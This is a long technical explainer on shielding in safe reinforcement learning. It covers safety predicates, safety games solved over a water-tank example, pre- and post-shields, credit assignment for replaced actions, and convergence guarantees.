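# Shielding with a prior safety model: judging whether an action is unsafe before it is executed

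## What a shield is and what it must know beforehand

Shielding is a technique for keeping a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, out of states that its designers regard as unsafe. A shield checks each action before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any action that a model predicts will lead to an unsafe state. The technique comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Its main attraction is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the agent never enters an unsafe state, or does so only with a bounded probability, both during and after training. Most of those assumptions concern information that someone must supply before the agent starts acting, namely which states are unsafe and how actions change the state.

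### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses a delivery drone as its running example. The state is the drone's cell on a city grid, the actions are moves in the four compass directions, and the agent has to deliver a package without hitting a building.

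The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write it as a tuple (S, s_I, A, P, R) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). S is the set of states, s_I the initial state and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action, and R gives the reward for each transition. If the drone flies north alongside a building in a crosswind, for example, P assigns probability p to reaching the next cell and 1 − p to hitting the building. The agent tries to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards r_t, each multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

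At the start the agent does not have P, so it has to explore by taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Common exploration rules either pick an action at random some of the time or treat untried actions as promising, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that such rules have no mechanism for avoiding danger. A badly chosen action can destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot escape. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that an agent that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. On a real robot that visit can mean a collision, while in a simulator it only uses a little computing time.

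### Penalties, constraints and blocking

Koenighofer and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups: shaping the reward to discourage unsafe actions, adding a separate cost function with a limit on it, and blocking unsafe actions at run time.

A penalty in the reward takes the least work to add, but somebody has to decide how large it should be. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive an answer for deterministic environments. They suppose that an agent in an unsafe state stays there forever and collects a reward of −C at every step, and that once disaster has become inevitable it arrives within H steps. An agent that makes the fatal move then collects at best the maximum reward r_max for H steps and −C from then on. An agent that stays safe collects at worst the minimum reward r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows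 that the safe action is worth more whenever

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. So the right penalty depends on how long before the accident the fatal move can occur, which depends on the environment's dynamics.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) warns that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and *CSPO* (2026) adds that large coefficients make the learning signal noisier and the resulting behavior too cautious. Alshiekh and colleagues saw something like this in a 9 × 9 grid world with walls and bombs. An unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, while a shielded agent and an unshielded one without the large penalties both did. The inequality also describes only the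 best policy. Whatever the value of C, an agent that learns only from its own experience incurs the penalty, probably many times, before it finds that policy. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by training partly inside a learned model of the environment, and they report fewer violations than competing methods, though not zero.

With a separate cost constraint, the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a given harm is worth. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues for constraints for this reason, since balancing the two in a single number can be extremely difficult in practice. In the usual formulation, the constrained MDP, each step has a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent maximizes its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below a budget d. Because the budget limits only the expected cost, a single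 run can exceed it. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the optimal policy picks each of two actions half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. A classic shield would always block the costly action, which rules out that policy. The shield is too strict if the cost is wear on a tire, but few people would call the mixed policy safe if the cost is a death.

Constraints alone do not solve the timing problem either. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states that methods that scale to complex tasks typically fail to ensure safety during learning, and that those with guarantees often struggle to scale.

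Blocking is the remedy that can work from the first step, because the judgment that an action is unsafe does not have to come from the agent's own experience. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and a post-shield overrides an unsafe choice after the agent has made it. Both need a source of information about which actions are unsafe.

### Why a list of unsafe states is not enough

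A shield judges whether an action is unsafe using a safety predicate and a safety model. The safety predicate is a yes-or-no test, fixed in advance, of whether a state (or a sequence of states) is unsafe. Engineers can often write one down. Thomas and colleagues give the examples of a robot colliding with surrounding objects, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient's blood glucose spiking. The safety model is the part of an environment model that the shield uses to predict whether an action leads to an unsafe state.

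Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading towards a cliff to explain why a shield needs to know the dynamics. The safety predicate is trivial, since a car that has gone over the edge is in an unsafe state and a car on the road is not. But the car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, while a test of its current state would still find it safe. A car at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, so at 30 meters from the edge it passes the test but can no longer stop in time. On a slippery surface, where it can brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it needs 100 meters and cannot stop in time even from 90. The predicate is the same on both surfaces, but the difference in dynamics changes where braking has to begin.

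A state like the one at 30 meters is a dangerous state, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but the agent can no longer guarantee that it will avoid an unsafe state. Thomas and colleagues call the deterministic version "irrecoverable", and they deliberately do not ask the engineer to list such states, because listing them would require knowledge of the dynamics. Computing a shield consists mostly of finding the dangerous states, usually with a safety game, which models the environment as an opponent.

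Alshiekh and colleagues require only an abstraction of the environment, a smaller model that merges states and keeps what matters for safety. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it includes every behavior possible in the real environment. For the car, it could include speed, distance and a lower bound on braking power, and leave out the scenery and the reward. If the designer assumes the road is always slippery, the shield starts braking at 100 meters even on dry days, which is safe but earlier than necessary. Underestimating the danger is worse because, as Koenighofer and colleagues note, the shield will not protect against reaching a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless.

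### Where the idea came from

Engineers were restricting machines in this way long before anyone attached a shield to a learning agent. In the early 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control, a theory for systems that move between discrete states, such as factory lines. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that the designer models the plant as a finite-state machine and divides its events into controllable and uncontrollable ones. A supervisor watches the sequence of events and disables as few controllable ones as possible while keeping the plant within its specification. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives the example of a simple machine that is idle, working or down. A supervisor could delay the start of a job on this machine but could not forbid a breakdown. The theory met a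 cool reception, and one anonymous journal reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering."

Simplex architectures added a fallback. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha observes that some components cannot be verified, such as very complex flight software or a patient pressing the button on a morphine pump. A command from such a component is still safe to execute if the resulting state stays within the range in which a simple, verified controller can keep the system stable. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws.

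*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for reactive systems, hardware that must respond to its inputs at every time step. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a misbehaving program or hold back its actions, but neither suits a traffic light, which must always show a signal. The shield instead corrects the controller's output instantly, and only when necessary.

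This shield needs no model of the traffic because all three rules are about the lights, which the shield sets. A shield for the car can set the brake but not the car's position, which follows from physics. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore had to add an abstraction of the environment as an input when they applied shielding to reinforcement learning in 2017.

### Can a shield do without prior knowledge?

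Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable. If the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment, without some approximate model "there is no way to know which actions are allowed."

Two environments can look identical in everything the agent has observed so far and still differ in which actions are safe. For example, accelerating now might send the car over a cliff in one, while in the other, braking would get it crushed by the truck behind and accelerating is the only way out. A shield with no other information receives the same input in both environments and has to return the same verdict, so it is wrong in one of them. To tell them apart, it needs information from outside the agent's experience.

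The most direct challenge comes from *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), which shows that an agent can identify unsafe actions without a model in finite expected time. Its simplest setting is a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The agent keeps trying machines and permanently drops any that does damage, so it never discards a perfectly safe one. If a machine does damage with probability μ on each pull, the agent takes 1/μ pulls on average to identify it as unsafe. For a machine that fails once in a hundred pulls, that is an average of a hundred pulls, the last of which causes damage. The paper extends the idea to MDPs and acknowledges that, without a model, unsafe events during training are unavoidable.

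So the result refutes a stronger claim than the one Alshiekh and colleagues need. Without prior knowledge, an agent can still learn what is unsafe if it survives its accidents, but it cannot avoid every accident from the first step onwards, which is the purpose of a shield. The slot machines also suggest that the condition about state-dependence is irrelevant to whether a shield needs prior knowledge. They have no states, so a fixed list of forbidden machines would be a perfect shield, but somebody would still have to supply the list. State-dependence only determines whether the prior can be a list or has to be something more like a model.

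Several methods need much less prior knowledge than the survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests. The survey overstates the case when it calls occasional violations inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), for example, begins with a small set of safe states and a set of possible outcomes for each untried action. The agent may try an action if all its possible outcomes are in the safe set, and it uses what it observes to expand that set.

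Wendl and colleagues start from a cautious backup policy instead. At each step, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over. They prove that the cost constraint holds in every training episode with high probability. The proof requires much less prior knowledge than a full model, but it still assumes, among other things, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, a learned model whose error bars contain the true dynamics, and a backup policy that is safe under every model compatible with the initial knowledge.

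*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces known transition probabilities with data from earlier runs or a simulator. This approach also needs prior knowledge, because somebody had to build the simulator or carry out the runs, presumably without this shield.

The software around shields has meanwhile become much easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a tool for computing shields, Tempest, into a component that practitioners can connect to their usual learning code, and supplies ready-made models for a family of small grid worlds. For any other environment, specifying the model is the requirement that remains. What the designer has to supply comes down to four things:

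- The unsafe states, in the form of the safety predicate.
- The possible transitions, meaning which states can follow each state and action. A superfluous transition makes the shield stricter than it needs to be, while a missing one can void the guarantee.
- The probabilities of those transitions, which a shield needs only if it tolerates some risk. A shield that tolerates none treats a rare transition exactly like a common one.
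- The current state. The predicate and the model both take a state as input, and a shield cannot correct a vision system that mistakes the cliff edge for more road.

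## Computing the forbidden actions from a known model

Once a designer has written down the unsafe states and the possible transitions, a program can work out the forbidden actions without further help. Alshiekh and colleagues turn the safety rules into an automaton, describe the environment with a second automaton, combine the two into a game, and solve the game to find every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. Their example is a hot-water tank, which is small enough to check by hand.

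The tank holds 100 liters, and an agent opens or closes its inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second. Whether it is open or closed, between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way not known in advance, so the agent has to learn which levels use less energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new setting for at least three seconds.

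### From rules to an automaton

The limits on the water level concern one state at a time, but the valve rule concerns a sequence of states. Alshiekh and colleagues write both in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over an endless series of time steps. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. X means "at the next step", G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step from now on" and U means "until". With one step per second, the tank has four rules:

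- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Under the third rule, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The fourth is the same rule for opening.

All four are safety properties, meaning that every violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterwards. Deadlines are also safety properties. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. If it hasn't arrived by then, the violation is final. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is not a safety property, because the drone might still arrive however long it has been flying.

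A program can translate any safety property in LTL into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that takes in one observation and one action at each step. The property holds as long as the machine stays in the states designated as safe. For the valve rule, the machine only has to track the current setting and whether the valve has kept it for one second, two seconds, or three or more. This takes six states, plus an error state for a valve that switches too early.

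The translation can require far more computation than this example suggests. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (2025) gives the standard bound, which is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A bound of the form 2^(2^n) already exceeds four billion at n = 5. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) notes that no method can avoid this in the worst case, although describing the automaton by logical formulas, instead of listing its states, reduces the description to single-exponential size. The valve rule, with its two nested three-second conditions, needs only six states. Safety properties are also easier to handle than full LTL because they lead to safety games, which *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) describes as "far easier to solve" than the games for the full logic.

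### The game against the environment

The second automaton is the abstraction of the environment. An observer function reduces each real state to a label, which here is the water level. The automaton records which labels can follow which, and it does not model the heater. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 liters a second, since at least 1 liter comes in and at most 1 goes out. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 liter a second.

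A state of the game is a pair, one state from each automaton, that records the status of the valve rule and the water level. The agent picks the valve setting, and an opponent called "the environment" picks any change of level that the abstraction allows. The agent wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. Koenighofer and colleagues derive the same kind of game from a Markov decision process by deleting the probabilities. If their drone flies north from cell 3A and the wind may push it sideways, the opponent decides whether it arrives in 3B or 4B.

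The game that Alshiekh and colleagues get for the tank has 602 states. These include one error state, into which they merge all violations of the rules, and one "paradise state" for every case where the water behaves in a way the abstraction excludes.

### Growing the set of dangerous states

The algorithm works backwards from the accidents. It begins with the set of unsafe states, D₀, and repeatedly adds every state in which the agent has run out of good options:

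D(i+1) = D(i) ∪ {s : for every action a, at least one possible next state lies in D(i)}

The algorithm stops when a round adds no states. The states it has added are the dangerous ones, and the states outside the final set form the winning region. In the drone's grid, for example, the algorithm adds cell 4A in the first round because the wind can carry the drone into the building at 5B whether it moves north or east.

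*Games on Graphs* (Giannetti, 2024) proves that this procedure sorts the states correctly. The proof gives each dangerous state a rank, equal to the round in which the procedure added it to the set. Whatever the agent does in a dangerous state, the environment can respond with a move to a state of lower rank. Ranks cannot fall forever, so the play eventually reaches an unsafe state. Outside the set, the agent always has an action whose possible outcomes all stay outside, so it can remain there indefinitely. Every state is therefore either dangerous or safe to continue from, and the right choice depends only on the current state.

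A simplified version of the tank, with levels in whole liters from 1 to 99, has 6 × 99 = 594 ordinary states. A valve that has been open for only one or two seconds has to stay open for another second, so at 98 or 99 liters the tank may overflow immediately. A valve that has been closed for one or two seconds has to stay closed, so at 1 liter the tank may run dry. These six states join the set in the first round. In the second round, the algorithm adds 96 and 97 liters for a valve that has been open for one second, and 2 liters for a valve that has been closed for one second. The third round adds nothing. Nine of the 594 states are dangerous, and the other 585 form the winning region:

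| How long the valve has kept its setting | Lowest safe level | Highest safe level |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 1 | 95 |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1 | 97 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 | 99 |
| Closed for 1 second | 3 | 99 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 2 | 99 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 | 99 |

The shield allows an action if every possible outcome lies inside this table. Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the agent wants to open it at 93 liters. In the worst case, the level rises by 2 liters per second and reaches 99 after three seconds, when the agent can close the valve again. From 94 liters, it could reach 100 in that time. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, the limit Alshiekh and colleagues report.

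When the tank is nearly empty, the dangerous action is closing the valve. If the agent closes it at 4 liters, three seconds of full outflow leave 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 liter. The agent can then reopen the valve, and the level stops falling because the inflow is at least as large as the outflow. If the agent closes the valve at 3 liters, the tank could be empty before the valve may open again. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. It also makes the agent close a valve that is still open at 98 liters and open one that is still closed at 1 liter.

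The forbidden actions are computed before the agent starts, so at run time a pre-shield or post-shield only has to track the game state and look up which actions are forbidden in it.

### What the computation costs

A simple implementation goes through the whole graph in every round, which takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard way to avoid this. The graph has separate nodes for the agent's turns and the environment's turns, and each agent node has a counter of the moves that are still safe. When a node is marked dangerous, the algorithm checks only the nodes that lead directly to it. An environment node is then marked dangerous immediately, because the environment could choose the move that leads to danger. An agent node's counter drops by one, and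 the node is marked dangerous when the counter reaches zero. The algorithm handles each transition at most once, so the running time is linear in the size of the graph.

Computing a shield is fast for small problems. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second and took two seconds to compute one that keeps a simulated car from hitting walls.

The graph can become too large to handle. Two tanks that share a rule, such as that their valves must never be open together, need a game with roughly 600 × 600 = 360,000 states. Four such tanks need about 130 billion. Without a shared rule, each tank could have its own small shield. Koenighofer and colleagues write that the state of the art can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the tool Tempest can handle only small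 state spaces because it stores every state explicitly.

Rules about motion make the graph grow especially fast. If a state contains only a car's position, calculating its speed takes two consecutive positions, its acceleration three, and its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) four. A limit on the k-th derivative therefore involves k + 1 consecutive positions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) shows that a shield can work with only the last k positions, because the candidate next position supplies the remaining one.

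They also prove that storing fewer than k positions is not always enough. In their counterexample, the environment shows the agent a 0 or a 1, the agent passes through a corridor of k − 1 identical cells, and at the end it has to repeat the digit. A shield that stores only k − 1 positions has no record of anything before the corridor, so it gets the digit wrong in one of the two cases.

With |S| positions and |A| actions, the running time of the direct method grows as |S|^(k+1) · |A|. For 1,000 positions and a limit on jerk, that is 10¹² steps for each action. But a car can reach only nearby positions in one step. If each position has at most ten successors and ten predecessors, the method only has to consider about a million histories.

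Cano and colleagues reduce the work further by solving for the speed limit first, then the acceleration limit, and so on, discarding every history that is already lost at a lower level. The reduction depends on how much the lower levels rule out. On a 40 × 40 grid with three limits, the standard construction took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory, while the level-by-level method took 1.4 seconds and 0.2 gigabytes. On a 540 × 120 grid with four limits, only the level-by-level method finished within the 60 seconds allowed, after discarding about 90% of the candidates. When the car could go faster and the limits were looser, the level-by-level method discarded none, and every method ran out of time.

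### Two proofs and their assumptions

The first proof shows that the shield is correct, meaning that an agent using it never breaks the rules and always has at least one action available. By definition, when the play is in the winning region, for every observation the environment can produce there is an action that leads to another winning state. The shield allows only such actions, so the play stays in the region at every step. The region contains no state that breaks the rules, except where the abstraction has already failed.

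This proof assumes that the abstraction is conservative, meaning that the environment's moves include everything the real tank can do. It also assumes that the play starts inside the winning region. A tank that starts at 99 liters and whose valve opened one second ago may overflow under any shield.

The shield must also receive the current observation before it judges an action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that treats shields in a general framework, extends the construction to observations that arrive several steps late. The guarantee still holds, but the equivalent game without delay can have exponentially more states.

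A shield could be correct simply by ignoring the agent and operating the valve itself according to a safe plan, but the agent would then learn nothing. The second proof therefore concerns minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only when it has to.

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment can force a violation after that action using only moves that the abstraction allows. Consider a second environment in which each of those moves has positive probability. There, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, no matter what the agent does afterwards. This environment fits the abstraction, and the agent's observations so far don't distinguish it from the real one. A shield that must be safe in every environment compatible with the abstraction therefore has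 to block the action.

Assuming nobody knows more than the abstraction contains, the shield interferes as little as possible, but its interference may be unnecessary in the actual tank. If the real pipe never delivers more than 1.5 liters a second, opening the valve at 94 liters is harmless because the level reaches at most 98.5. The shield still blocks the action because the designer wrote 2 liters a second into the model.

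*Towards Responsible AI* states the result more precisely, using a shield's interference set, which is the set of situations in which the shield would overrule a given agent. The thesis proves that, among all correct shields, the one built from the whole winning region has the smallest interference set for every agent. This measure counts every intervention equally, whether it delays the agent by a second or an hour.

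The thesis also corrects an earlier definition, under which a shield should permit any run that never enters an unsafe state. Whether a run meets that definition can only be judged in hindsight. If an agent opens the valve at 96 liters, a lucky outflow may prevent a spill, but the shield has to decide before anyone knows what will happen in the next three seconds.

For properties outside the safety class, a least-interfering shield may not exist. The thesis gives the example of an agent with two actions, a and b, that must choose a at least once. A correct shield must eventually intervene if the agent keeps choosing b. However long it waits, there is another agent that has behaved identically so far but would have chosen a one step later, and for that agent the intervention was unnecessary.

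### When the environment leaves the abstraction

Suppose somebody replaces the inlet pipe with a wider one that delivers 3 liters a second. The agent opens the valve at 93 liters, as the shield allows, and one second later the level is 96. The abstraction has no such transition, so the game moves to the paradise state. This state counts as a win for the agent whatever happens next, so from then on the shield allows every action. If the valve stays open, the tank overflows two seconds later.

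The construction has to count such cases as won. If they counted as lost, the opponent could win any play by doing something the abstraction rules out, the winning region would be empty, and there would be no shield even for a tank that behaves exactly as modeled. The correctness proof therefore shows only that the shielded system cannot break the rules unless the environment has first departed from the abstraction.

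A shield can at least detect this kind of departure, because the game enters a recognizable state. A designer could attach an alarm to that state, or replace the blanket permission with a backup policy. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback, such as braking or landing, for probabilistic shields that end up outside the winning region, and the same precaution makes sense here.

Other failures never appear in the game. If the level sensor sticks at 50 liters, its readings remain consistent with the abstraction, which allows the level to stay the same whether the valve is open or closed. The game therefore stays in its winning region even as the real tank overflows.

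### The price of assuming the worst

In the game, a transition is either possible or impossible. *Towards Responsible AI* states that any environment move with non-zero probability counts as possible, "no matter how low" that probability is. For the simplified tank at 94 liters, opening the valve causes an overflow only if maximum inflow and zero outflow occur together for three consecutive seconds. If they occurred together in one second out of a hundred, independently each time, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. The shield still forbids the action, just as it would if the overflow were certain.

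A worst-case guarantee is useful because it doesn't require probabilities, and Koenighofer and colleagues point out that there may not be enough data to estimate them. It also suits environments with other agents, whose behavior may have no stable probabilities. One of the grid worlds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* contains an opponent that patrols a fixed route, but the shield's model represents it as a hostile player. The guarantee doesn't depend on the route, so it would still hold if the opponent began to chase the agent, but the shield can block moves that are harmless against the actual patrol.

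In the tank example, the agent loses only a few liters of usable range at the top and bottom, but a small change to the model can leave it with no safe action at all. Suppose the designer adds the realistic possibility that the valve may jam permanently when it opens. The opponent can then jam the valve and let the tank overflow if the agent ever opens it, or drain the tank if the agent never does. The backward algorithm now marks every state as dangerous, and the winning region is empty, however rarely real valves jam. Koenighofer and colleagues note that when no safe action exists, the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement if possible. The designer can leave the jam out of the model, which makes the guarantee conditional on its never happening, or assign it a probability and accept a small risk.

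## Connecting the shield to a learning agent

Solving the game produces a table of allowed actions for each game state. Alshiekh and colleagues connect this table to a learning agent as either a pre-shield or a post-shield. Both keep the agent inside the winning region, but the placement changes what the agent learns from, which affects how fast it learns and how it behaves if someone later removes the shield.

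### Before or after the choice

A pre-shield starts each time step by reading the current observation and sending the agent a list of safe actions. The agent picks one, the environment returns a reward and the next state, and the shield updates its record of the game. If the tank's valve has been closed for a while and the water is at 95 liters, the only action on the list is to keep the valve closed.

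The list usually takes the form of a mask. Many learning algorithms use a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the others so they add up to one. If the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield forbids the first, the agent picks the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4.

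A Q-learning agent estimates the value of every action in every state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the agent must apply the mask both when choosing an action and when estimating the best value it can get from the next state. Otherwise, that estimate could depend on an action the shield will never allow. Koenighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO) already have masked versions, but that a pre-shield can be hard to add to algorithms that don't.

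A post-shield is easier to add. The agent picks an action, and the shield passes it on if it is safe and substitutes a safe one if it isn't. The agent doesn't have to be designed for the shield, so a post-shield also works with a policy that no longer learns.

An arbitrary substitute may be bad for the task, so Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions. If a robot ranks north, east and west in that order and there is a wall to the north, the shield sends it east. The shield chooses an action itself only if every action in the ranking is unsafe.

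Rankings don't suit continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle. For these, a post-shield can replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or the output of a fail-safe controller, or it can "project" the action, which means executing the closest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues compared random replacement, projection and masking on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three methods prevented every violation. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Projection puts the system at the edge of what is safe, where a small numerical error can matter and few safe actions may remain at the next step.

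### Credit for a replaced action

When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent has one reward and two actions, the one it proposed and the one the shield executed. The executed action gets the observed reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the proposed action or giving it the same reward as the executed one.

Suppose the agent proposes opening the tank's valve at 95 liters and the shield keeps it closed. If proposing to open the valve earns the same reward as proposing to keep it closed, the agent's value estimates for the two actions converge to the same number, because the shield makes their consequences identical. The agent therefore doesn't learn to prefer the safe action, and without the shield it might well open the valve and flood the room.

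A punishment lowers the estimated value of opening the valve, so the agent can learn to avoid the action without spilling water. Alshiekh and colleagues still keep the shield on after training, because the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. The agent receives punishments only for unsafe actions it has proposed, and it may not have proposed every unsafe action in every state.

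The agent can also update only on the executed action. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent would otherwise attribute outcomes to actions that never took place. But the agent then gets no feedback on its unsafe proposal, and it still depends on the shield.

In Krasowski and colleagues' comparison, penalizing the agent for proposing unsafe actions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Training only on the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. They suggest that a replacement action can be very different from what the policy would have chosen, which is a problem for algorithms such as PPO that assume their training data come from the current policy.

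Projection creates a further difficulty, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. Suppose a robot can safely drive at up to 2 meters per second and would do best at 1.5. Whether the agent proposes 3 or 5, the shield executes 2 and the reward is the same. Most algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy in small steps toward higher estimated value. Above 2 the estimate is flat, so the policy can get stuck there and never find 1.5. In the paper's quadrotor illustration, the policy had not reached the safe range after 50 updates.

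A common remedy is to subtract w(a − a′)² from the reward, where a is the proposed action, a′ the executed one and w a weight. With w = 1, the penalty is 9 for proposing 5 and 1 for proposing 3. The estimated value now rises as the proposed action falls towards 2, and once the policy is back in the safe range, the ordinary reward can guide it to 1.5. Markgraf and colleagues also note that an inaccurate value estimate may reduce the problem by itself, since it is unlikely to be perfectly flat.

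### Why learning still converges

For some learning algorithms, there are proofs that they converge to an optimal policy in any MDP if they explore enough. Alshiekh and colleagues extend these proofs to shielded agents by treating the shield as part of the environment. The combined state consists of the environment's state s and the shield's state q. If a post-shield turns a proposed action a into σ(s, q, a), the probability of reaching the next environment state s′ is

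P′(s′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, σ(s, q, a)).

The reward changes in the same way. For a pre-shield, the combined process omits the forbidden actions. In both cases the result is another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one.

The argument holds only if the agent observes the shield's state as well as the environment's. At 96 liters, for example, the tank's shield lets the agent close a valve that has been open for three seconds but overrides the same action if the valve has been open for only two. An agent that sees only the water level can't predict from its observations whether the action will work. The agent doesn't need to observe the shield's state if the rules concern only single states and its observation of the environment already determines the state of the abstraction.

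The shield must also follow a fixed rule. It may choose its substitutes at random, but the probabilities can't change over time.

Convergence alone doesn't guarantee a good final policy. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee for what they call a perfect safety filter ("safety filter" is the usual name in robotics for something like a post-shield). A perfect filter overrides an action only if the action could take the system out of the true winning region. They prove that if a policy is within ε of optimal in the filtered environment, then the filtered policy is within ε of the best policy that never violates safety. This holds because a perfect filter never interferes with a policy that is always safe, so the best such policy is still available.

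A shield computed from a conservative abstraction usually blocks some safe actions too. The agent then converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best safe policy.

If the shield changes during training, the same action in the same state can have different effects at different times. The combined process is then no longer a fixed MDP, so the convergence proof doesn't apply, although learning may still work. *FAITH* (2026) holds its learned filter fixed during each policy update, but its equivalence result covers only a perfect filter, which a learned one approximates. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead adds the shield's history and remaining safety budget to the state. Because the shield adapts by a fixed rule, the combination is again an MDP, though with a much larger state. Changing the shield also complicates exploration.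 *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trade-off between staying safe and collecting the data needed to improve the shield.

### Does a shield speed up learning?

The first evidence came from Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments in 2017. In the 9 × 9 grid world mentioned earlier, a robot had to visit colored regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15 × 9 grid world, it had to avoid walls and an opponent circling the center. Computing the shield from a precise model of the grid took 2 seconds for the first and 0.6 seconds for the second.

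Only the unshielded agents had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. Rankings helped because the agent could update its estimates for up to four actions per step. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe ones found the optimal path. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or that received punishments, learned a worse path. Krasowski and colleagues later found the opposite for penalties, so the best way to assign credit seems to depend on the task and the algorithm.

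The other three tasks were more varied:

- **Driving.** A car had to circle a block clockwise in an area of 480 × 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, the agent controls a submarine that rescues divers. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded agent never broke either rule, but it scored no better than the unshielded one.
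- **Water tank.** Shielded and unshielded agents all reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones got there much sooner.

Koenighofer and colleagues' review adds a demonstration with two drones. The agent controls one and has to deliver a package without hitting a building or the other drone. The pre-shield treats the other drone as a hostile player. The agent gets a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for safety violations and a small penalty for each step.

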